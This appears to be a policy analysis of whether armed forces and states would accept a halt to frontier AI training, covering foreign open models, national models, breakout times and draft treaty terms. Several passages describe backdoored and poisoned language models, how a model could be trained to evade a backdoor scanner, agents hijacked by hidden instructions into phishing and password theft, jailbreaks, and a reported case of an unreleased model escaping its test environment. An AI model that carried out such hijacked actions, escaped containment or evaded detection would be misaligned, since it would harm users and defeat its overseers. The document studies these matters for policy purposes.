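Inspecting the weights does not rule out a backdoor either, because they are billions of numbers and researchers can trace only part of what those numbers do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning would reveal. The paper also proves that a backdoor can stay hidden when the weights are inspected, but only for models much simpler than today's language models, so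 better inspection methods might still work.

Backdoor detection has improved. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that works because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment acts like a trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

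Suppose a ministry thought there was a one in ten chance that a foreign model contained this kind of backdoor. If the scanner missed 5 in 41 and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the probability to

(0.1 × 5/41) / (0.1 × 5/41 + 0.9) ≈ 1.3 per cent

Passing the scan would be useful reassurance, but the ministry could not rely on it fully. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly flawed code has no fixed response for the scan to look for. A developer could also read the paper and train its model to pass the scan.

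No one has publicly shown that a major foreign developer planted a backdoor in a language model it released. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but this describes only a possibility, and the security research it cited concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app. Malware is also a separate problem from a backdoor. Some older file formats for weights can carry a program that runs when the file opens, but newer ones hold only numbers, so a careful buyer can avoid this risk by using them. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, which is true but isn't evidence of sabotage.

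Two tests of code written by Chinese models have found behaviour that looks something like a backdoor. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek R1, which it ran from the downloaded weights. Security flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the programs when the prompt contained nothing political, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Its code was 19 per cent more likely to be vulnerable when the customer was a US defence contractor, which would raise a normal rate of 20 per cent, for example, to about 24 per cent.

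CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had planned this. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line might have given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code. That is plausible, although a saboteur might also choose a small effect because it is harder to notice. Whatever the cause, a contractor can reduce the risk by leaving the customer's name out of the prompt and checking the code with other tools, as it should with code from any model.

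### Political slant

Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so some slant in Chinese models is a matter of policy. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured this slant in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The ratio does not show how often this happened, and it could still be fairly rare in DeepSeek's models.

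CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it censored heavily when questioned in Chinese but much less in English. An intelligence service that tested a model only in English could therefore miss the censorship until analysts used the model on Chinese documents. CNAS judged in June 2026 that alignment with the party was deepening with every new Chinese model.

A model's slant probably matters little for maintenance records or travel forms. It could matter a lot in a summary of a dispute over Taiwan, especially if the model leaves facts out, because readers can spot false statements more easily than omissions.

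A state that has the weights can correct some of the bias trained into a foreign model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity used around 40,000 prompts and reported that the model reasoned as well as before. An army could easily do the same, but this kind of fine-tuning works best on topics that someone has thought to check.

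American models have slants too. The Pentagon's AI strategy makes "objectivity" a buying criterion even though the Pentagon's suppliers are American, and a Chinese officer would have reason to distrust an American model's account of Taiwan. Training its own model lets a state choose the slant but doesn't necessarily remove it.

### Weaker security

CAISI's most important security result for armed forces concerns agent hijacking. An attacker hides instructions in the web pages, emails or files that an agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. CAISI found that agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using American frontier models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

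Instructions in the material an agent reads can hijack it even when the model runs locally. A closed network limits the damage because the agent cannot email anyone outside, but it could still delete files or give a commander a false summary.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards. With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Armies may mind this less than a company would, because they often want a model to answer questions about weapons. R1 came first in EdgeRunner AI's test of refusals because it readily answered such questions.

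Eric Hartford, who fine-tunes open models, criticized the evaluation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025). He argued that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft, and that officials were presenting ordinary engineering weaknesses as a foreign threat. He had a point about the presentation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and President Trump's AI plan had told CAISI to assess "adversary" systems. But the political purpose does not make the hijacking result wrong, and a ministry considering DeepSeek would want to know about it.

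The results are also old. CAISI tested three models from 2025, and CNAS was still citing the twelvefold figure in June 2026. NIST lists newer evaluations, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July measured how well it could attack other systems, so its low score does not show how well it resists attack.

A model's country of origin does not determine how secure it is. A careful foreign developer could build a more secure model than a careless domestic one. Armies can also limit what an agent may do and require a person to approve risky steps, although these measures reduce the time the agent saves.

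### Dependence on the next version

The House committees argue that Chinese developers are using cheap open models to make foreign users dependent on them. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If access were restricted, an army would keep the weights it already had, but they would become outdated as its rivals adopted newer models.

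Replacing a model can take months. The American delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. The Pentagon took about as long to move its classified work off Claude, which suggests that American customers can face the same difficulty with an American supplier.

A restraint agreement would reduce only the worry that foreign developers will withhold new frontier models, since they would have none to withhold. The other concerns would remain, and might grow as armies put the same models to more uses. But testers would have longer to examine each model, instead of starting again with a new version every few months.

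### What the rules forbid

Section 1532 of the annual US defence act, which Congress passed in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The section also bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the Pentagon. The defence secretary can waive the ban for research, testing, counterterrorism and essential missions, among other purposes.

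The law does not by itself ban other Chinese models such as Qwen, Kimi or GLM. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, required the secretary only to "consider" guidance on other developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Contractors must avoid those developers' models only if he issues it. Two accounts describe a broader ban. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for suppliers, treats AI from any company based in China as covered. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on systems from all four countries.

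A separate section of the act requires the Director of National Intelligence to have DeepSeek removed from the intelligence agencies' systems. Another requires a Pentagon security policy that covers poisoned data and would apply to American models too.

The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies it considers tied to China's military. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 188 companies. Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened to sue. A ban on contracts does little to stop anyone from using an open-weight model, because users can download Qwen without signing a contract with Alibaba. Airbnb, which runs customised Qwen models on American servers, told the House committees that it had never paid a Chinese model developer.

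The DHS order, published on 20 October, covers civilian agencies but not national security systems. Besides banning DeepSeek's app, it requires agencies to remove outside products built on DeepSeek's models unless they obtain an exception. But most of the dangers that DHS listed come from the company's servers and app, which a locally run copy does not use. Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far and politicising trade.

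In November the House committees proposed extending federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek, but the proposals are not law. IANS reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from work under federal contracts and from the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 recommendations also include an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components in an AI product, and a national effort to build American open-weight models.

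Buyers would need such a list because a product's name may not reveal its base model. Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere, partly prompted the inquiry. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites reports that Anysphere built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A defence contractor could use such a tool without knowing that its base model was Chinese.

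China has been trying to remove foreign technology for years. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported on Document 79, a 2022 directive for state-owned companies to replace foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Many PLA purchasing notices include a similar requirement.

### Distrust in practice

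Military researchers have been less cautious than these rules suggest. Chinese teams used Llama for ChatBIT, radar jamming and simulated troops. In May 2025, after DeepSeek had become popular, a PLA laboratory was still asking for a model that probably descended from Llama.

South Korea's defence ministry blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over fears of data collection and leaks, according to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But a year later, researchers funded mostly by Hanwha Systems built the SALUTE model from Qwen. The two decisions are compatible because the ministry blocked an online service that sends text to China, while the researchers downloaded the model and trained it on public documents.

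These cases show that foreign origin does not stop a military research team from using a convenient model. They are weaker evidence about operational use, because a backdoor in an experiment on public manuals would do little harm. The PLA's published purchase requests are more revealing, because they shifted to Chinese models once good ones were available. This suggests that its researchers had tolerated Llama without trusting it. Price, Chinese-language ability and American restrictions also favoured the change, so distrust was probably only one reason.

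### Training a national model

Several governments have responded by supporting models trained at home. South Korea has the most explicit programme. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build "sovereign" models, with about 530 billion won ($390 million) in public support. It planned to eliminate teams in rounds, and its target was a model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models.

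The outcome of the first round, in January 2026, depended partly on what counted as "domestic". The government dropped Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, because its model processed images with a component whose weights came from Qwen. The head of another company, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its model from Zhipu's GLM. He apologised after Upstage presented its training records in public. The records were stronger evidence of the model's origin than a comparison of the weights had been.

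France relies on a private company, Mistral. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and related agencies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral had raised €1.7 billion from investors in September 2025, and in December it had released the weights of Mistral Large 3, which it trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

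India's government subsidises computing. It gave the startup Sarvam access to 4,096 H100 chips, a subsidy worth about 99 crore rupees (roughly $11 million). Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters in early 2026.

The table uses figures the developers published and the formula C = 6 × N × D, where N counts only the active parameters.

| Model | Country | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
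|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | India | 105 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Upstage's Solar Open 100B | South Korea | 102 billion | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| SK Telecom's A.X K1 | South Korea | 519 billion | 33 billion | About 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 675 billion | 41 billion | Not published | Unknown |

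The number of chips Mistral had puts a rough upper limit on the compute used to train its model. At the H100 rate used earlier, which should be about right for the H200, 3,000 chips would need about two years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

None of these national models matched the frontier at release. LG's K-EXAONE, the highest-ranked South Korean model, placed seventh among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026, and even the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones. The national models are probably good enough for much translation, drafting and document work, particularly in their own languages, but there are few public military tests of them.

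A state therefore does not need frontier training to get a model it can trust more. The extra trust comes from choosing the data, keeping records and knowing who did the work, all of which a state can do when training a model at the level of those already public. A treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow a training run 50 times the size of A.X K1's, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow Sarvam's model and rule out both South Korean models in the table.

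A domestically trained model can also pick up traits from a foreign one through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Many developers use distillation to save money. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned them. A second model trained on those lists then picked owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. A national programme that distilled Qwen into a base it had trained itself would probably avoid this hidden transfer, but its model could still learn any slant or flawed code that appeared openly in Qwen's answers.

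Targets like South Korea's, which is to reach 95 per cent of the leading models' performance, create pressure for frontier training because each new frontier model raises the performance required. If frontier training stopped, the target would stay fixed, and South Korea could approach it with better data and more efficient methods as well as larger training runs. A government that wanted only a trustworthy model for routine work could accept such a halt, but one that wanted to lead in cyber operations would still object, because an entirely domestic model can still be worse than a rival's.

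## Would states keep the ability to resume frontier training?

A state that stopped frontier training would probably keep much of its ability to resume it, because companies and government agencies would still need chips and engineers to run existing models. The state could then restart training if a rival broke a restraint agreement. But the rival would have the same ability, so it is less clear whether this ability would make an agreement safer. States have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons for decades.

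### The nuclear precedent

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons but has not built any. Producing the fissile material is the hardest step, so *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) defines a latent state as one with a working plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Japan is the usual example. It has ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts international inspections, but in 1999 US military intelligence estimated that it could make a crude bomb within a year. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a book chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, cites other analysts' estimates of less than six months and of two years.

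Some states acquire this capacity for civilian reasons. RSIS (2026) reports that countries are considering their own enrichment plants in case of shocks to the supply of reactor fuel. Scholars call it "hedging" when a state deliberately keeps the weapons option open. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) used hedging to help explain why the dozens of nuclear powers predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint, and warned that some states might still abandon that restraint.

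Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build a bomb, or nuclear latency, between 1939 and 2012. Only ten went on to build one. With other factors held at their averages, other states were nearly 40 per cent less likely to start military disputes with latent states between 1945 and 2000. Fuhrmann and Tkach called this evidence preliminary and did not claim that latency caused the difference. They also put countries with a single laboratory-sized plant in the same category as Japan. Mehta and Whitlark, however, concluded in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) that latency by itself "provides few security benefits".

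Latency can also help a state bargain. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) examines how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used the threat of building a bomb to seek concessions from superpowers. More capacity did not always help. A state needs enough capacity to make the threat believable, but the closer it gets to a bomb, the harder it is for others to trust its promise to hold back.

The same capacity can provoke an attack. Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 because it feared they might be used to make weapons. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, states with this capacity also seemed more likely to start disputes, but the effect disappeared after controlling for active weapons programmes. The intention to build a bomb may therefore have mattered more than the capacity.

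A restraint agreement would most resemble a plan that the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed in 1984. Nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them, so any aggressor would have to expect nuclear retaliation after a delay. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, objected that the plan assumed "a world-wide and long-sighted wisdom". The theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that the ability to rebuild would deter nobody and would invite instability. No one has tried Schell's plan, and the historical evidence comes from a world in which some states had finished weapons. It is therefore only a loose guide to a world in which every state has stopped frontier training but can resume it.

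### What resuming would take

To resume frontier training, a state would need chips, power, staff, data and methods, including many methods that developers don't publish. Military use of open models would preserve only a small part of this capacity. The PLA laboratory described earlier asked for 16 chips, and the doctrine stage of South Korea's SALUTE model took about three hours on one chip.

Civilian demand would keep far more chips running. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an example in which a company that slows down cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. The company could later move the chips back to training.

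| Ingredient | What running and adapting existing models would preserve | What could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Most data-centre chips, since many can both run and train models | The fast connections that let a very large number of chips work on one run |
| Power | Sites, cooling and grid connections | Little |
| Staff | Engineers who fine-tune models, build tools and run data centres | Researchers who design new models, if they move to other work |
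| Data | Stored training sets and records of how people use models | New text collections and new tasks for reinforcement learning |
| Unpublished methods | Code and written records | Knowledge that people never wrote down |
| Practice in very large runs | Almost none | Skill at keeping a run going for months |

These entries are judgements, because no public study has measured how quickly such skills fade.

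An army that downloads a model's weights does not learn from them how the developer made the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, counts a wide range of techniques as frontier methods, including the choice of training data and ways of dividing a training run among many chips. An army can fine-tune a model for years without learning most of these techniques.

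Practice at scale matters partly because chip failures are far more frequent in large training runs. If a chip fails once every five years on average, a team with 16 chips will have a failure about every four months, while a team with 100,000 will have one every 26 minutes. The larger team needs software that detects each failure, replaces the chip and restarts training from a recent saved copy. Adapting a model for a headquarters does not require anyone to build or test such software.

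OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic then temporarily halted some reinforcement learning. A company that keeps its teams and chips together probably loses little in a short pause. Resuming after a halt lasting years would be much harder, especially if the best researchers no longer expected to train another frontier model.

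### How long would a breakout take?

In arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to produce a forbidden weapon once it decided to. For a training run, the simplest estimate is

time = F / (n × r × u)

where F is the run's training compute, n is the number of chips, r is each chip's maximum speed, and u is the share of that speed the run achieves. The draft treaty's figure for 16 H100 chips implies a maximum of about 10^15 FLOP per second each. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips deliver

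100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would therefore take about 145 days. A million chips would finish it in about two weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would take 29 days on the smaller cluster.

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second. This matches the threshold for data centres in a US order that the Trump administration has since revoked, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need 70 megawatts. A million would need 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station.

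The estimate covers only the training run. Before the run starts, the state has to take chips from other users, connect them, prepare the data and try out its methods on smaller models. Failed runs add more time. Afterwards, the state has to test the model and install it on military networks. A state responding to cheating also has to discover the cheating first.

Suppose detection takes two months, the decision to restart takes one, preparation takes three and installation takes one. The whole response, including the training run, would then take nearly 12 months with 100,000 chips and about seven and a half with a million. Having ten times as many chips shortens the training run by 90 per cent but the whole response by only about a third. These delays are invented, but they suggest that a state with plenty of chips would gain more from faster detection and a prepared team than from buying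 more chips.

Nuclear history is a reason to be wary of precise breakout times. Estimates for Japan differ by a factor of at least four. After spending much of the previous decade building nuclear infrastructure, Iraq began a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991. It lost the Gulf War before then, and Fuhrmann thinks it is unclear whether a longer war would have given it enough time.

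### Would a hedge make an agreement steadier?

The main argument for a hedge is that it limits the harm from being cheated. In the earlier example, a state scored 100 if both sides stopped, 90 if both trained and 70 if only its rival trained, so it could accept a chance of cheating (p) of up to one in three. If the state can detect the cheating, restart and catch up by halfway through the period the scores cover, it gets 70 for the first half and 90 for the second, an average of 80. Its expected score from stopping is then 100 − 20p, so it can accept a p of up to one in two.

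The hedge also makes cheating less attractive. A state that trains alone for the whole period scores 120. If its rival catches up after a fraction x of the period, the cheat's average is

120x + 90(1 − x)

If x is less than one third, this is below the 100 it would get by complying, so a fast enough response removes the reason to cheat.

Leaders have made nuclear threats of this kind. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said in 1961 that his country would get nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel built them, and the Shah of Iran made a similar threat in 1974. Fuhrmann thinks both leaders were also implicitly promising not to build a bomb if their rivals didn't.

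The economist Gan (2026) applies this logic to frontier training in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan gives each state 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without an effective response, and 1.0 if both race. A 32 per cent chance that the other side catches the cheating in time is enough to remove the gain, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it is far from perfect, provided that the other side is able and willing to restart training.

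A state that is able to resume training might not be willing to. If it thinks a race would very likely end in catastrophe, it may prefer to stay stopped even after discovering cheating, and its threat to restart would then not be credible. Gan finds that, in a version of the model where racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

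The argument against hedging is that it also helps every rival return to the frontier sooner. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both stop training. Both keep adding chips, and total computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The gap between their models stays the same during the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond.

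The first figure is longer than the six-month gap because the follower's early progress comes mostly from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and that help fades as the follower catches up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that slower American companies would leave Chinese ones with less to distil or steal. In Gan's model, a follower that relies on its own research catches up faster, needing only 4.4 months from the start if it has as much computing power as the leader.

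As the time to respond shrinks, the states have to pay for more monitoring. In the main example, an agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile for almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worthwhile from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The more useful result is the general one that a hedge that grows during a pause can undermine the agreement it was meant to protect.

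Short breakout times could also start a race to resume frontier training. Suppose inspectors find an undeclared cluster of chips. If a rival could finish a training run in two weeks, a government would have little time to find out whether the cluster was being used for frontier training. The government might resume its own training as a precaution, and the rival would then have good reason to do the same.

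Fast restarts on both sides would partly offset each other, because a state that could also finish a run in two weeks would lose less by waiting for proof that the other was cheating. But detection may not get any faster. If inspectors take three months to notice a secret run, they will catch a five-month run two months before it ends but notice a two-week run only after it has finished. An agreement would therefore be more stable if both sides could restart, but only slowly and openly.

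Volpe's trade-off applies here too. The United States has far more computing power than China, so its threat to resume frontier training would be easy to believe, but its promise not to would be harder to trust. China might see any growth in American data centres as preparation for a breakout, even if the chips were used only to serve customers.

The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, calls it a "sneak-out" when a state makes bomb material at a secret plant, and a "creep-out" when it slowly raises production at a plant that inspectors already watch. Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran all tried to sneak out and were caught before they succeeded. Creeping out may be easier with AI, because a state could add chips to its declared data centres every year and attribute the growth to demand, which would often be hard to disprove.

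### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Model weights are much easier to multiply than bombs. A state must produce more plutonium for each new bomb, but once it has trained a model, it can copy the weights in minutes or hours and run as many copies as its chips allow. A successful breakout would therefore produce a usable force almost at once. But easy copying could also help the victim, which might steal the new weights, or distil the model if the cheating state offered it to the public.

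A state could even store an unreleased model, such as one of Anthropic's, on a disk before an agreement began. It could then start a breakout by installing that model or training it further, without the 145-day run.

An AI hedge needs constant purchases because chips wear out and newer ones overtake them within a few years, whereas fissile material can be stored for decades. If a state stopped replacing its chips, its breakout time would get longer. If its computing power instead doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the same run would take 36 days after one year and nine days after two. States that import their chips have a weaker hedge, because a foreign supplier could stop selling them replacements.

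Methods also improve during a pause, partly through work that an agreement would probably allow, such as making existing models cheaper to run. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result each year, a run that once needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need a quarter of that after two years. With 16 times the computing power as well, the run would take little more than two days. Almost all of the breakout time would then be spent preparing the run and installing the model.

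Catching up late is also a bigger disadvantage in AI than in nuclear weapons. A small nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy that built its own years earlier and has many more bombs. But if a cyber unit gets a model as good as a cheating rival's five months after the rival did, it may still be five months behind, because the rival may have improved its model in the meantime. Stored models would still do a state's routine work if a rival cheated, so the state would need a hedge mainly for contests like cyber operations, where catching up late helps least.

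## Would security establishments accept an end to frontier training?

The ability to restart frontier training would make stopping less risky, but defence ministries and intelligence agencies would still ask what they would lose in the meantime. The argument that they would lose little can be set out in steps:

1. Open models already meet most military needs.
2. Armed forces could lawfully go on adapting those models.
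3. The remaining needs are few, or it is disputed whether they require a frontier model.
4. Rivals would stop too.
5. Therefore, stopping would cost a state little security.

Premise 1 covers tasks like translation, for which a good enough model will suffice regardless of what rivals have. Premise 4 covers contests like cyber attack, where success depends on being ahead. A ministry that was sure its rivals would stop frontier training could worry less about premise 3, because no rival could pull further ahead. Premise 3 matters most to a ministry that doubts its rivals will stop or faces an enemy outside the agreement.

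Even a sound argument would show only that countries would give up little by stopping, and officials would also need a reason to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty mentioned earlier, states that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

### Who rejects which premise?

The Pentagon's leaders reject premise 1, at least when they talk about buying AI. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ruled out using months-old models, though he assumed that newer ones would keep appearing. Governments that distrust foreign models have another objection to premise 1, because the strongest open models are Chinese.

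Cyber specialists are more likely to reject premise 3. Booz Allen wants clear superiority over America's rivals, and a model available to everyone can't provide that.

Some security scholars dispute premise 4. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI with general human-level abilities. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. That distinction is hard to enforce for language models because the same weights can serve both.

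Rivals might also refuse the terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably of China's AI progress, to encourage a mutual deal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

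That gap creates a problem for negotiators. China would find it harder to accept a strict agreement, which limited research as well as training, because it would have few lawful ways to catch up. A looser agreement, with only a high limit on training compute, would be harder for the United States to accept, because Chinese developers could keep improving their methods while American companies lost the advantage of having more chips.

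The people who wrote the draft treaty want states to stop frontier training, but they list the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. They think the plan is worth that loss because they expect a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks) to end in human extinction.

### Open models depend on frontier training

Premise 1 also has a weakness. Open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones partly because other companies keep training at the frontier. Open-weight developers can distil the closed models, read published research and see which new abilities are possible. Some also do large training runs of their own.

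If frontier training stopped, armies could keep running and adapting the models they had already downloaded, but they would not get better base models. The three-month lag reported in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how useful open models would be several years into a halt. It matters more whether today's models are good enough in absolute terms.

Existing open-weight models would stay good enough for translating equipment manuals. But if an agency kept using the same model to triage intercepts, an enemy could study it and learn how to fool it. Fine-tuning could correct some of the weaknesses, but each new version would still be built on the same base model.

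Open models might make one last gain after a halt by distilling the closed models that already existed. The Shanghai team that trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1 used only 10,750 examples, which takes very little computing. Closed developers could prevent this by cutting off access. If they didn't, open developers would eventually copy what they could and have no stronger models left to learn from.

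How completely progress stopped would depend on what the agreement limited. Finke points out that a limit on training compute would not pause AI development by itself, because better data and methods would still improve models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If that factor is g, a model that takes F operations to train today would come within a limit of L operations after

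years = log(F / L) / log(g)

The table applies this to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Limit on training compute | Time until a Grok 4-level model fits, at 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 18 months | About 5 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 5 years 8 months | About 18 months |

Methods would probably improve more slowly without frontier runs to learn from, so the true times could be longer. Still, under the higher limit, armies could expect open models to keep improving. A ministry would find that limit easier to accept, but the agreement would do less to prevent the dangers that justified it.

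### What would the draft agreements allow?

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had similar aims. Its preamble called for eliminating AI races between countries and between companies, and for delaying human-level AI until the international community was confident of controlling it.

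MIRI's much more detailed version would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement, including through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Smaller runs would need approval only above 10^22 FLOP. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times the 10^24 limit, so no developer could lawfully train another model on that scale.

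The draft would let armed forces keep running the models they already have, including open ones. It treats stopping people from using already published weights as infeasible. It treats preventing large modifications to those models as feasible, so it limits further training separately.

Most military adaptation would fall well below even the lowest threshold. On the assumptions used earlier, the fine-tuning that produced ChatBIT took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/800 of the amount that needs approval. An army could train a 31-billion-parameter model on about 54 billion tokens before reaching the threshold. The doctrine collection used for South Korea's SALUTE model had 107 million tokens.

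An army that wanted to do more would have to report the training run in advance and let the treaty's technical staff examine all the code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The Pentagon would presumably refuse to let Chinese inspectors approve training on classified intelligence, and the PLA would presumably object to American inspectors for the same reason.

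The draft would also affect the hardware that armies use to run models. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this limit to a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The 16 chips that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 would be at the limit, and so exempt. But even the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, slightly more than 16 H100s have, so an army would have to declare a headquarters cluster that ran it. An army could run Reflection's Beam on four chips without declaring them.

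The draft makes some allowance for secrecy: sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. It acknowledges that militaries might want no monitoring at all, and that special treatment could make the agreement seem unfair. Barnett, who co-wrote it, warns that states might keep military data centres out of any tracking scheme or stockpile chips before an agreement took effect.

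A state could also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. But the inspection would need the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence services.

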